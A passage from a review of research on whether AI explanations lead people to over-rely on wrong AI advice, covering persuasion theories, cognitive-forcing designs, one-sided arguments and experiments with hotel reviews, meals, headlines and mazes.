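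Another experiment fits the account better. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) told participants that they had an important fact the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI in 77.3% of decisions when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. Extensive reasoning might have persuaded them more than brief reasoning if they had been weighing the arguments, so the similar rates suggest that they responded to the presence of reasoning. Agreement rates alone do not show whether they thought the AI was more competent.

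### From perceived competence to acceptance

There is better evidence that people defer more to an AI they believe is competent. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, people who saw a statement of the AI's accuracy accepted its advice more often. The researchers chose at random who saw the statement, so it must have caused the increase, probably by changing beliefs about the AI's ability.

Other studies measure such beliefs and test whether they correlate with reliance. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) ran an experiment with a conversational assistant and found that people who trusted the assistant's competence relied on it more, whereas emotional trust did not predict reliance. Framing the explanations to suit the user's context did not change trust, and the study found no evidence that the framing affected reliance through trust.

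Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to trace the whole sequence from explanation to harmful switching, meaning giving up a right first answer for the AI's wrong one. Their 200 participants judged whether each of 12 used cars cost more or less than $15,000, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. The researchers altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had influenced the AI's answer. No participants were told which answers were correct.

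After the last car, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was (its perceived transparency), how competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. The researchers then fitted a path model, a set of equations that estimates how strongly each measure is associated with the next when the others are held constant. A path of 0.2 means that people who are one standard deviation higher on one measure tend to be 0.2 standard deviations higher on the next. The strength of an indirect route is the product of the paths along it.

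| Route from perceived transparency to harmful switching | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | 0.211 |
| Through responsibility shifted to the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 | 0.217 |
| All routes together | −0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 | 0.173 |

According to this model, people who found the AI's reasoning clearer made more harmful switches overall. They usually trusted the AI's competence more and held it more responsible, and both judgments were associated with more harmful switches. Among people who trusted its competence equally and gave it equal responsibility, those who found its reasoning clearer were less likely to be misled.

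Someone who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to examine the AI's advice. If an explanation makes it seem that the AI made the decision, that person may feel less need to check the advice, even if they don't think the AI is especially competent.

### What the path model can establish

Matschak and colleagues assigned explanations at random, so they can attribute differences between the two groups to the explanations. But they only measured whether people found the AI clear, trusted it or held it responsible, so the links involving these judgments are correlations and could run the other way. A person who has followed the AI several times may afterwards rate it as competent because that makes sense of their own choices. The problem is worse for responsibility, since one question asked whether the outcome was the AI's "responsibility (contribution)", and someone who switched often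 could truthfully say that the AI had contributed more.

The evidence for a direct benefit of transparency is also weak. In the raw data, people who found the AI clearer made slightly more harmful switches (a correlation of 0.139). The benefit appears only when the model holds trust and responsibility constant, and it is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Transparency and trust had a correlation of 0.774, so the estimated benefit depends heavily on the few people who found the AI clear but not competent, or the reverse.

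The random assignment allows a simpler test, which is to compare people who saw explanations with people who did not:

- The correlation between seeing explanations and harmful switching was only 0.105. This amounts to about 0.3 more harmful switches per person over 12 cars. If explanations had no effect, a correlation at least this large would still occur about 14% of the time.
- The correlation between seeing explanations and trust in the AI's competence was 0.097, or about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. This too could easily be chance.

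The study is therefore weak evidence that explanations increased either perceived competence or overreliance. Its strongest results are correlations between people's ratings and their behaviour, whether or not they saw an explanation.

Matschak and colleagues emphasise that trust and responsibility predicted harmful switching but not helpful switching, in which people replace a wrong answer with the AI's right one. This contrast is doubtful because helpful switches were so rare, at 0.6 per person, that the study had little chance of detecting a link. With all routes combined, transparency was related to helpful switching about as strongly as to harmful switching (0.174 and 0.173). A difference between the two would be odd for a competence cue, which should make people accept right and wrong advice alike.

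### How much of the chain is established

The evidence is fairly strong that people accept more advice from an AI they think is competent, mainly because statements about the AI's accuracy were randomly assigned. The evidence that explanations create this belief is mixed. Explanations raised perceived competence when systems gave wrong answers about pictures, but had no detectable effect on it for the Reddit assistant, the hiring algorithm or the car-price AI.

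Even if every link in the path model were causal, explanations would have only a small effect through perceived competence. They raised perceived transparency by 0.192, so the effect along the full path is 0.192 × 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.04. That is about 0.11 extra harmful switches per person over 12 cars, or one for every nine people. This is only slightly more than a third of the observed difference between the groups, and that difference may be due to chance.

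A better test would randomly vary both the explanation and what people know about the AI's accuracy. If explanations work by making the AI seem competent, they should have little effect once people have a reliable accuracy figure. The experiments by Bansal and colleagues came fairly close to this test because they showed confidence scores with and without explanations. Explanations apparently increased overreliance on two of their three tasks, so they may also persuade people in some way other than by making the AI seem competent.

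## Dual-process theories of persuasion and tests of whether people read explanations

A competence cue should most influence people who do not examine the advice. Two theories from the psychology of persuasion predict when people examine a message and when they rely on cues. Applied to AI advice, the theories predict who will notice that an explanation is bad.

### Two routes to persuasion

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) assume that people want correct opinions but cannot think hard about every message they receive. They use "elaboration" to mean thinking about the arguments in a message and relating them to what one already knows. How much people elaborate depends on their motivation, for example whether the issue affects them, and on their ability, for example whether they know the subject and are free from distraction.

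When people's motivation and ability to think about a message are both high, they take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, and their opinion depends mainly on how good they find the arguments. When either is low, they take the peripheral route, and simple cues such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments matter more. Petty and Cacioppo imagine an advertisement that lists 20 reasons to buy a brand of cigarettes. Teenagers who do not smoke might briefly think better of the brand just because there are so many reasons.

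People who take the central route can still reach false conclusions, because they may think hard but mainly come up with thoughts that favour one side. Petty and Cacioppo call this biased elaboration.

### Thinking until confident enough

Chaiken (1980) drew a similar distinction in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*. In systematic processing, people examine a message's content. In heuristic processing, they apply a learned rule, such as "experts are usually right". In her first experiment, people received two or six arguments from a likeable or dislikeable speaker. When the issue mattered to them, six arguments changed their opinions more than two did, and the speaker's likeability made no difference. When it did not matter, the likeable speaker changed their opinions more, and the number of arguments made no difference.

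In 1989 Chaiken, Liberman and Eagly added the sufficiency principle, which holds that people balance the wish to save effort against the wish to be confident in their judgment. They continue processing as long as

actual confidence < desired confidence,

and stop once they are confident enough. Sometimes a cue is enough to get them there. If not, they examine the content, provided that they are able to and expect it to help. The heuristic-systematic model also allows people to use cues and examine content at the same time.

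For example, suppose someone wants to be 80% confident before making a decision. An AI's recommendation leaves them 70% confident, so they study the case themselves. If an explanation had raised their confidence to 85%, they would have decided without studying the case or checking whether the explanation was sound. An explanation could therefore increase overreliance by leading people to stop looking for errors too early. Higher stakes should counteract this, because they raise the confidence people want.

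### An exam next year or in ten years

The classic experiment on the two routes is Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. They asked 145 students at the University of Missouri to listen to a recording, supposedly to rate its broadcast quality. It argued that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The researchers varied three things:

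- Personal relevance: the new policy would start the following year, when it would affect the students, or in ten years.
- Source: the recording was based on a report by a national commission under a Princeton professor, or by a class at a local high school.
- Arguments: the recording gave eight strong arguments, such as evidence that the exams had reversed a decline in test scores elsewhere, or eight weak ones, such as the career of a friend who had taken one.

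Chaiken had varied the number of arguments, which people can notice without thinking about any of them. Petty and colleagues kept the number at eight so that the arguments could have an effect only if students considered their merits.

The table shows students' attitudes to the exam as standardised scores, with higher scores meaning more support. Students who heard no recording scored −0.18.

| | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
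|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert source | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong arguments, high-school source | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak arguments, expert source | −0.38 | 0.25 |
| Weak arguments, high-school source | −0.58 | −0.64 |

When the exam would affect the students, strong arguments raised support by an average of 1.11 compared with weak ones, while an expert source raised it by only 0.12. When the exam was ten years away, strong arguments raised support by 0.34 and an expert source by 0.71. Both effects differed significantly between the two conditions, though the difference for expertise was only just significant (p < 0.05). Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found the same pattern in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, which used magazine advertisements featuring either sports celebrities or ordinary people.

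Students remembered about as many arguments when the exam was ten years away as when it was soon, and those who remembered more did not agree more. The students whose exam was ten years away had taken in the arguments but gave them less weight. A memory test can therefore show that someone read an explanation, but not that they judged its quality.

One weakness of the design that matters for AI advice is that cues and arguments are hard to separate. Students who heard strong arguments rated the speaker as much more qualified than students who heard weak ones (7.6 against 4.9 out of 11). This difference was larger than the one between the expert and high-school sources (6.8 against 5.7). The content of a good explanation may likewise make an AI seem more competent.

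Second, "strong" in this experiment means persuasive to people who think about the argument. The researchers chose the strong arguments because they had produced mostly favourable thoughts in an earlier test, so a convincing argument for a false conclusion would also count as strong. Areni and Lutz (1988) add in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* that such experiments mix two qualities, argument valence and argument strength. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken define valence as how desirable the effects of a policy would be and strength as how probable those effects are. Whether a hotel review is fake does not depend on desirability, so if the classic results depend partly on valence, they may carry over only partly to factual advice.

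### The difference from System 1 and System 2

Papers on AI advice often cite a more general theory that divides thinking into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, use it to argue that people rarely analyse each explanation and instead develop general rules about when to follow the AI. Matschak and colleagues use it to interpret their results on used cars.

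People can think slowly and deliberately about cues, so the peripheral route isn't the same as System 1. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of an unprepared student in a multiple-choice exam. The student may reason that "a" is seldom the right answer and that the last two answers were both "c", and so choose "b". This takes conscious effort, but the student isn't thinking about the subject of the question.

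Someone might carefully work out how often an AI has been right and then follow its advice without considering the explanation. This takes deliberate thought and may be a sensible strategy, but it is still the peripheral route. Taking longer over a decision therefore does not show that a person has checked the AI's reasons, because they may have been thinking about the AI's record or the case itself.

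### Predictions for AI advice

If the two theories apply to AI advice, the presence of an explanation and the quality of its reasons should matter to different people.

| | Low motivation or ability | High motivation and ability |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an explanation, or making it longer | Raises acceptance | Has little effect in itself |
| Giving better reasons | Has little effect | Raises acceptance |

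The copying-machine experiment fits this pattern, since an empty reason worked only for small favours, but its samples were small.

The prediction about length is less well supported than the one about quality. In a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, people who seemed to be using heuristics agreed more when given nine arguments than when given three, according to *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985). But in Chaiken's experiment, people who did not care about the issue were no more persuaded by six arguments than by two. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, people agreed with AI advice at almost the same rate whether the reasoning was brief or extensive.

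More motivation should reduce overreliance only if explanations for wrong answers are visibly worse than those for right ones. Someone who thinks hard about an argument for a wrong answer in Bansal and colleagues' law school task may find it convincing. Motivation also helps little when people lack the ability to evaluate an explanation, for example when they cannot judge whether the highlighted words in a hotel review are good evidence.

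### Forcing people to think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested whether making people think reduces overreliance. They borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis interrupt quick judgments. Participants saw photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with a similar-tasting ingredient that had fewer. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for each. It identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. In the other cases it had failed to recognise that ingredient, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see the mistake.

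Some participants had no AI. Others saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score when the AI was unsure. The remaining participants used one of three forcing designs:

- On demand: they saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- Update: they made their own choice first and could then change it.
- Wait: they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message stated that the AI was processing the image.

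The analysis covers 199 online workers, each of whom used two designs, with 12 scored meals per design. The table shows the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong advice accepted | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points (p = 0.003), but wrong advice still did harm, since people without AI were right far more often on the same meals. Forcing did not detectably improve accuracy over all meals or reduce how often people accepted the AI's complete wrong answer, including the replacement (26% against 30%).

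Because the AI was right on 75% of the meals, the figures for all meals imply that people accepted about 72% of the right advice when they saw the explanation immediately and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore reduced acceptance of both right and wrong advice, but it reduced acceptance of wrong advice more. The gap between the two rates grew from about 8 points to 19, which suggests that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. Because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, the small drop in its acceptance cancelled out most of the benefit of accepting less wrong advice.

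This agrees with the prediction that people who think more distinguish better between good and bad explanations. But the improvement may not have come from the explanations. All three designs gave people time to judge the meal before they saw the AI's reasons, and the on-demand design let them avoid the advice altogether. Someone who has already noticed the potatoes can judge the meal without the AI's list, which omits them. The published comparisons also include no group that saw the AI's advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations caused the overreliance that forcing reduced.

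Forcing lowered user ratings less than the paper's summary suggests. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate explanations (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but did not trust them (3.72 against 3.91) or like them (3.62 against 3.78) significantly less. They found the task about equally difficult with both. A correlation gives stronger evidence of a trade-off, since people who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. But people who accept wrong advice may like a system because they have not noticed its errors, so the correlation does not show that a design must be unpopular to work.

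### Partial explanations

Another way to make people think is to leave part of the explanation for them to complete. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested this in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network of weighted connections. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

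Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, and full explanations reduced it further. This suggests that people used the content of the explanations and benefited from having more of it. If partial explanations had helped mainly by forcing people to fill in the gaps, they should have outperformed full ones.

This is also a clear exception to the finding that explanations raise acceptance of wrong advice. The reason may be the tasks, since a person can add up the lengths along a path or look at a corrected word, and a full explanation may make an error easy to confirm. People can't confirm an error this way from an explanation of a hotel review or a defendant's risk of reoffending.

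### People who enjoy thinking

Researchers can measure people's motivation instead of changing it. Need for cognition is a personality trait, defined as how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. According to the persuasion theories, people with a high need for cognition should pay more attention to the quality of an explanation and less to its presence.

De Jong and colleagues found that these people benefited more from explanations. Buçinca and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about forcing after dividing participants into a higher and a lower half. Forcing reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 77% to 57% in the higher half (p = 0.004) and from 50% to 37% in the lower half, where the change was not significant. However, they tested each half separately and do not report testing whether the two reductions differed. When the AI was wrong, forcing increased correct answers by similar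 amounts, 21 points in the higher half and 17 in the lower. The main sign of an unequal benefit is that only the higher half significantly improved at choosing both the ingredient and its replacement.

In the same figures, the half of participants who enjoyed thinking more accepted 77% of the wrong advice without forcing, and the other half accepted 50%. Both halves rarely found the right ingredient (8% and 9% of cases). The lower half accepted less wrong advice because they more often chose a different wrong ingredient. With about ten ingredients to choose from, a low rate of overreliance can reflect poor performance rather than careful checking.

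Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, report a result that fits the theories less well. They reanalysed 242 people's decisions about loans and job applicants. Some people had seen feature weights for the particular case, and others more general rules or summaries of the model. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people low in need for cognition copied its answer in 11% of cases with feature weights, compared with about 28% with general explanations. For people high in need for cognition, feature weights instead raised copying from 17% to about 24%.

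Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking may have studied the feature weights more closely and persuaded themselves that the AI's answer was right. Petty and Cacioppo's theory allows for this, which they call biased elaboration. But the theory can then explain both better and worse error detection by careful thinkers, so it makes no firm prediction unless researchers can specify beforehand when the thinking will be biased.

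The result is also uncertain because it depends on only 133 decisions, fewer than one per person, and the difference between the two groups is only just significant (p = 0.041). The published regression for the hiring task implies much higher rates of copying, which fall from about 81% to 62% in one group and rise from about 67% to 80% in the other. The direction is the same, but the two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. The study also compares two kinds of explanation only with each other, so it cannot show how either compares with no explanation.

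The loan decisions came from a larger experiment with 288 people, which Cau and Spano describe in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (2025). There, people high and low in need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy or reported mental effort, and both groups ranked the explanation as more important than the AI's confidence and accuracy. Cau and Spano suggest that need for cognition may matter less in complex tasks.

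Personality is an imperfect substitute for motivation because researchers cannot assign it at random. In the experiment on meals, people high in need for cognition chose the right ingredient 67% of the time, compared with 44% for the others. Those high in need for cognition may have been better at the task as well as keener to think about it.

### One process or two

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the division into two routes. In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, they argue that people use cues and arguments in the same way, as evidence. Someone who believes that experts are usually right will take an expert's recommendation of an exam as support for it, just as someone who believes that higher scores mean better education will take a rise in test scores elsewhere as support.

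On this view, the classic experiments mixed up the type of evidence with how hard it was to use. The students in Petty and colleagues' experiment could learn who wrote the report from a short phrase, but they had to listen to eight arguments to judge their quality. People with little motivation use whatever evidence is easiest. If the information about the source were long and complicated and the arguments short and simple, unmotivated people should rely on the arguments instead.

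Petty, Wheeler and Bizer defended the two routes in the same journal issue. One reply is that the original theory, in Petty and Cacioppo's 1986 account, already allowed a feature such as a speaker's expertise to serve as an argument, act as a cue or change how much people think, depending on the situation. Motivated people might therefore examine the speaker's expertise as evidence. This reply protects the theory but makes it harder to test, because researchers must show which role a feature played in each case.

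For AI advice, the dual-process and single-process views differ most clearly when an explanation is short and obviously bad. On the dual-process view, people who lack motivation respond only to the presence of an explanation, so they should accept the advice anyway, whereas on the single-process view they use any evidence that is easy to process, so they should reject it. The random highlights on pictures of cats and dogs lowered students' opinion of the AI, which fits the single-process view better. But those students had to rate every highlight, so they could not ignore them.

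A direct test would vary the quality of explanations and people's motivation in the same experiment, and report results for right and wrong advice separately. The AI studies closest to this design each cover only part of it. Buçinca and colleagues changed how much people had to think but gave them all the same kind of explanation. Sergeeva and colleagues compared plausible arguments with poor ones, and Cau and Spano compared two kinds of explanation among people who differed in a personality trait. To answer Kruglanski and Thompson, researchers would also have to make good and bad explanations equally long and easy to check. Otherwise, unmotivated people might appear to ignore quality only because it was hard to see.

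## Reasons that argue only for the AI's answer

People may read an AI's explanation and be misled by its content. This is the main rival to the competence-cue account, in which people barely examine the explanation. An explanation of a wrong answer usually gives only the evidence for that answer, so even an attentive reader may become more convinced of a mistake.

### Treating an answer as if it were true

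This idea comes from research on how people judge their own hypotheses. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews studies in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after having to explain or imagine it. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an early example by Ross and colleagues. Participants read case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later do a specific thing, such as contribute to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but they still judged it more likely than people who had not explained it did.

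Koehler argues that people who explain a claim temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. This assumption affects how they picture the problem, how they weigh the evidence and what else they look for. Suppose an AI labels a hotel review deceptive, and someone tries to see why. Vague praise now looks like a sign that the review was made up, although a real guest might have written it too. The label seems to fit, and the person never asks whether "genuine" would fit equally well.

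Most of these participants wrote their own explanations, while AI users read ready-made ones. Tešić and Hahn state that providing an explanation for an event consistently raises confidence in it, but they cite Koehler's review as part of the evidence, so this is not independent support. Koehler argues that any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it. Following an AI's argument for its answer may be such a task.

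### Explanations that changed what people looked at

The account holds only if people use the content of explanations, and Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) found in *Expl(AI)ned* that they do. In their first study, 607 people decided whether to lend money to a series of strangers after seeing ten traits of each, such as patience and competitiveness. If the borrower repaid, the lender's money doubled; if not, the lender lost it. An AI that was right about 70% of the time predicted whether each borrower would repay. About half of the participants also saw coloured bars showing how strongly each trait counted for or against repayment.

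The bars presented competitiveness as the strongest sign that a borrower would not repay, and its influence on people's decisions more than tripled. The influence of patience almost doubled. Agreeableness had mattered most to people at first, but the bars showed that it hardly affected the AI's prediction, and its influence fell by 45%. People could not have made these adjustments without reading the bars. Both groups estimated the AI's accuracy at about 71%, so the bars changed decisions without making the AI seem more accurate.

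However, people followed the AI less often when they saw the bars. They overrode 27.8% of its predictions with bars and 22.6% without them (p < 0.001), according to an earlier version of the paper (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021). Explanations usually have the opposite effect. The bars may have lowered acceptance because they showed evidence for both answers. Even when the AI predicted repayment, red bars marked the traits that counted against repayment, which gave people grounds to refuse the loan.

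Participants later judged some of the same borrowers without the AI. Competitiveness and patience kept some of their added influence, but agreeableness regained its original importance. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports existing beliefs and discount the rest. Their evidence is indirect. If they are right, agreeableness should have recovered most among people who had ranked it first, but the difference between them and the others was not significant. A second study, in which 153 real-estate professionals estimated the prices of German apartments, also found lasting changes in how people used information.

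### Convincing arguments for false answers

Language models can write an argument for almost any answer. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3, an early language model, to complete sentences that began "This is true because" or "This is false because", regardless of whether the statement was true. The model was therefore explaining an answer already assumed to be correct, much as Koehler's participants had been.

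The experiment's main results come from 11,780 ratings of news headlines by 589 participants. They rated how true each headline was from 1 to 5, saw the AI label it true or false, and could then change their rating. Some saw only the label, and others also saw an explanation. Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a wrong explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points (p = 0.009) and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72 (p = 0.0001).

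People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by wrong labels. But adding explanations did not have a detectably larger effect on them, which fits better with explanations persuading people through their content than with explanations making the AI seem competent.

Danry and colleagues also report that wrong explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, a comparison they had not planned in advance. If people's first ratings were already roughly right, honest explanations had less room to move them, so the result does not necessarily mean that false arguments are more persuasive.

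Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested more natural answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no and two-option questions with answers from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. ChatGPT wrote the explanations after being asked why a given answer, right or wrong, was correct. Some answers also came with three links to real, mostly accurate web pages.

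| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw only the AI's answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Averaged over the versions with and without links, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 8.8 percentage points and of wrong answers by 6.7, so they did little to help people tell the two apart.

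Links alone helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Adding an explanation removed most of the links' benefit when the answer was wrong. Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. Without links, 65% of people who saw only a wrong answer wrote one, compared with 28% of those who also saw an explanation. Koehler's account predicts this if explanations narrow the search for evidence, but people might also stop asking because they feel confident enough or trust the AI more.

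### When the argument contradicts itself

If people respond to an explanation's content, a visible flaw should make it less persuasive. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half.

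People accepted 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations and 69.7% with contradictory ones (p = 0.002), compared with 73.2% without explanations. These figures include answers with and without links. The contradictory explanations thus seem to have lost their persuasive effect. Even so, people accepted most of the wrong answers that the accompanying text contradicted, so many missed or ignored the contradiction.

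Danry and colleagues examined logically invalid explanations, which could be true even if the AI's verdict was false. These were less persuasive than valid explanations when the headline was false (p = 0.02), but not detectably less persuasive when the AI labelled a true headline false (p = 0.13).

Neither study tested the same question with both a sound and a flawed argument for the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues used the contradictions that happened to arise, and Danry and colleagues had only one deceptive explanation per headline. People may have been more sceptical of the answers with flawed arguments even without those flaws. For instance, a false claim about Brazil is easier to recognise for someone who already has a rough idea of its population.

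### Giving arguments for both answers

If one-sided reasons cause the problem, reasons for the other answer should reduce it. They do when people write the reasons themselves. Hirt and Markman found in two experiments that people made less biased forecasts after explaining two possible outcomes rather than one, even if the second was not the opposite of the first. People who explained a second outcome went on to consider others. A third experiment showed that the benefit depended on how plausible people found the alternative.

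Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested ready-made arguments. The 80 participants each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check against Wikipedia. One group saw only the claims. Others also saw Wikipedia passages, an explanation from ChatGPT that included its verdict, or both. The last group saw an argument that the claim was true beside an argument that it was false, with no overall verdict. The table shows participants' accuracy, split by whether ChatGPT's verdict in the one-sided explanation was right.

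| What people saw | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% |

Compared with a one-sided explanation, arguments for both answers raised accuracy by 21 points when the verdict was wrong (p = 0.009) and lowered it by 14 points when the verdict was right (p = 0.008). Which format is better overall therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the AI's accuracy, the two formats are equally good when

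0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.73p + 0.56(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.6. Arguments for both answers produce more correct decisions only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, and at that rate people would be right on about 76% of claims with one-sided explanations and 69% with arguments for both answers. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, the gap would grow to about 12 points. Arguments for both answers could still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

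The loss occurs because people have to decide which argument is better, and the wrong one can be convincing. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers for career wins. ChatGPT correctly put him fifth when arguing against the claim, but repeated that he was third when arguing for it. A reader who did not know the ranking had no way to tell which argument was right.

In about 27% of the comments on how they decided, participants mentioned that both arguments supported the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side, which revealed the right one. A model that argued equally well for both sides would remove this clue, so the format might work less well with models more capable than the GPT-3.5 version that Si and colleagues used.

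People in the experiment who saw both arguments did not see ChatGPT's verdict, so the improvement when ChatGPT was wrong may have come from hiding its answer rather than from showing the opposing argument. No group saw the verdict without an explanation, so the low accuracy of 35% cannot be attributed to the explanation alone. Each group also had only 16 people.

Bansal and colleagues avoided this confound by keeping the AI's recommendation on the screen when they showed evidence for its top two answers. Accuracy was no better than when they showed evidence for only one answer. Si and colleagues recommend the source passages instead for anyone with time to read them. People took 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with a one-sided explanation, but they were right more often with the passages when ChatGPT was wrong.

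### Separating persuasive content from a competence cue

If people are persuaded by an explanation's argument, scrambled or very weak content should remove the effect, but if any explanation is enough, the effect should remain. The existing results are mixed. In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations no longer raised acceptance when they were contradictory, but random highlights on hotel reviews and an empty reason on a mathematics website did raise it. Both accounts could be right if content matters mainly when its flaws are as easy to spot as two conflicting population figures.

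Flawed content is also an imperfect test. An AI that contradicts itself may seem less competent, so a fall in acceptance would still be consistent with the cue account. Researchers could address this by showing people the same arguments without mentioning an AI. A good argument should still persuade them, but they could not infer an AI's competence from it. Koehler's review already suggests that the adviser is not essential, since people became more confident in possibilities they had explained themselves.

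Another test would keep the AI's recommendation and add an equally long argument for the other answer. If one-sidedness is what raises acceptance, people should accept the recommendation less often. If explanations instead work as a cue that the AI is competent, people should accept it about as often as before, because an AI that can discuss both sides should seem no less competent. Bansal and colleagues ran something close to this test with their adaptive explanations, which lowered agreement when the AI was unsure, but they reported no significance test.

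## The effort of checking an explanation

People may accept wrong AI advice because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort, even though they could find the mistake if they looked. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier.

### When checking pays

On this view, a person checks a recommendation when

reward for a right answer × gain in accuracy from checking > effort of checking,

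with the effort expressed in the same units as the reward. Suppose a worker earns 10 cents for each right answer, the AI is right 80% of the time, and a worker who checks its answers gets 95% right. Checking is then worth

10 cents × (0.95 − 0.80) = 1.5 cents per item.

If the worker's time is worth $12 an hour, 1.5 cents pays for 4.5 seconds. An explanation that cuts the time for a check from 20 seconds to three should therefore lead the worker to start checking, but one that takes as long to study as the problem itself should make no difference. The rule also implies that people check less as the AI improves. If the AI is right 94% of the time, the same check is worth only 0.1 cents.

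An explanation could even discourage checking. If it makes the AI seem right 90% of the time instead of 80%, checking seems worth 0.5 cents instead of 1.5. An explanation could therefore act as a competence cue and still affect people by changing whether they think checking is worthwhile.

### Five experiments with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports the main test, a set of five experiments with 731 online workers. Participants had to find which of a maze's four possible exits connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests (83.5%). Some participants also saw the AI's path to that exit highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.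 Participants received feedback during practice but not during the test, and most earned a flat $4 for about 20 minutes.

The first experiment varied the size of the maze and had 340 participants. The researchers report effects as model coefficients. The table converts these to odds ratios, assuming they are log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. A ratio above 1 means that people accepted more wrong suggestions without the highlighted path than with it.

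| Maze | Odds of accepting a wrong suggestion, without path ÷ with path (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10 squares) | 1.2 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| Medium (25 × 25) | 2.5 (0.7 to 8.0) |
| Hard (50 × 50) | 5.7 (2.4 to 16) |

Explanations clearly reduced overreliance only on hard mazes. At a ratio of 5.7, someone who would accept half of the wrong suggestions without a path would accept about 15% with one. Accuracy on hard mazes also rose.

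The benefit may grow with difficulty, but this is less certain. The three intervals overlap widely, and the result for easy mazes is compatible with a large effect in either direction. Even without explanations, people accepted far fewer wrong suggestions on easy mazes than on medium ones, so there was little overreliance for an explanation to prevent.

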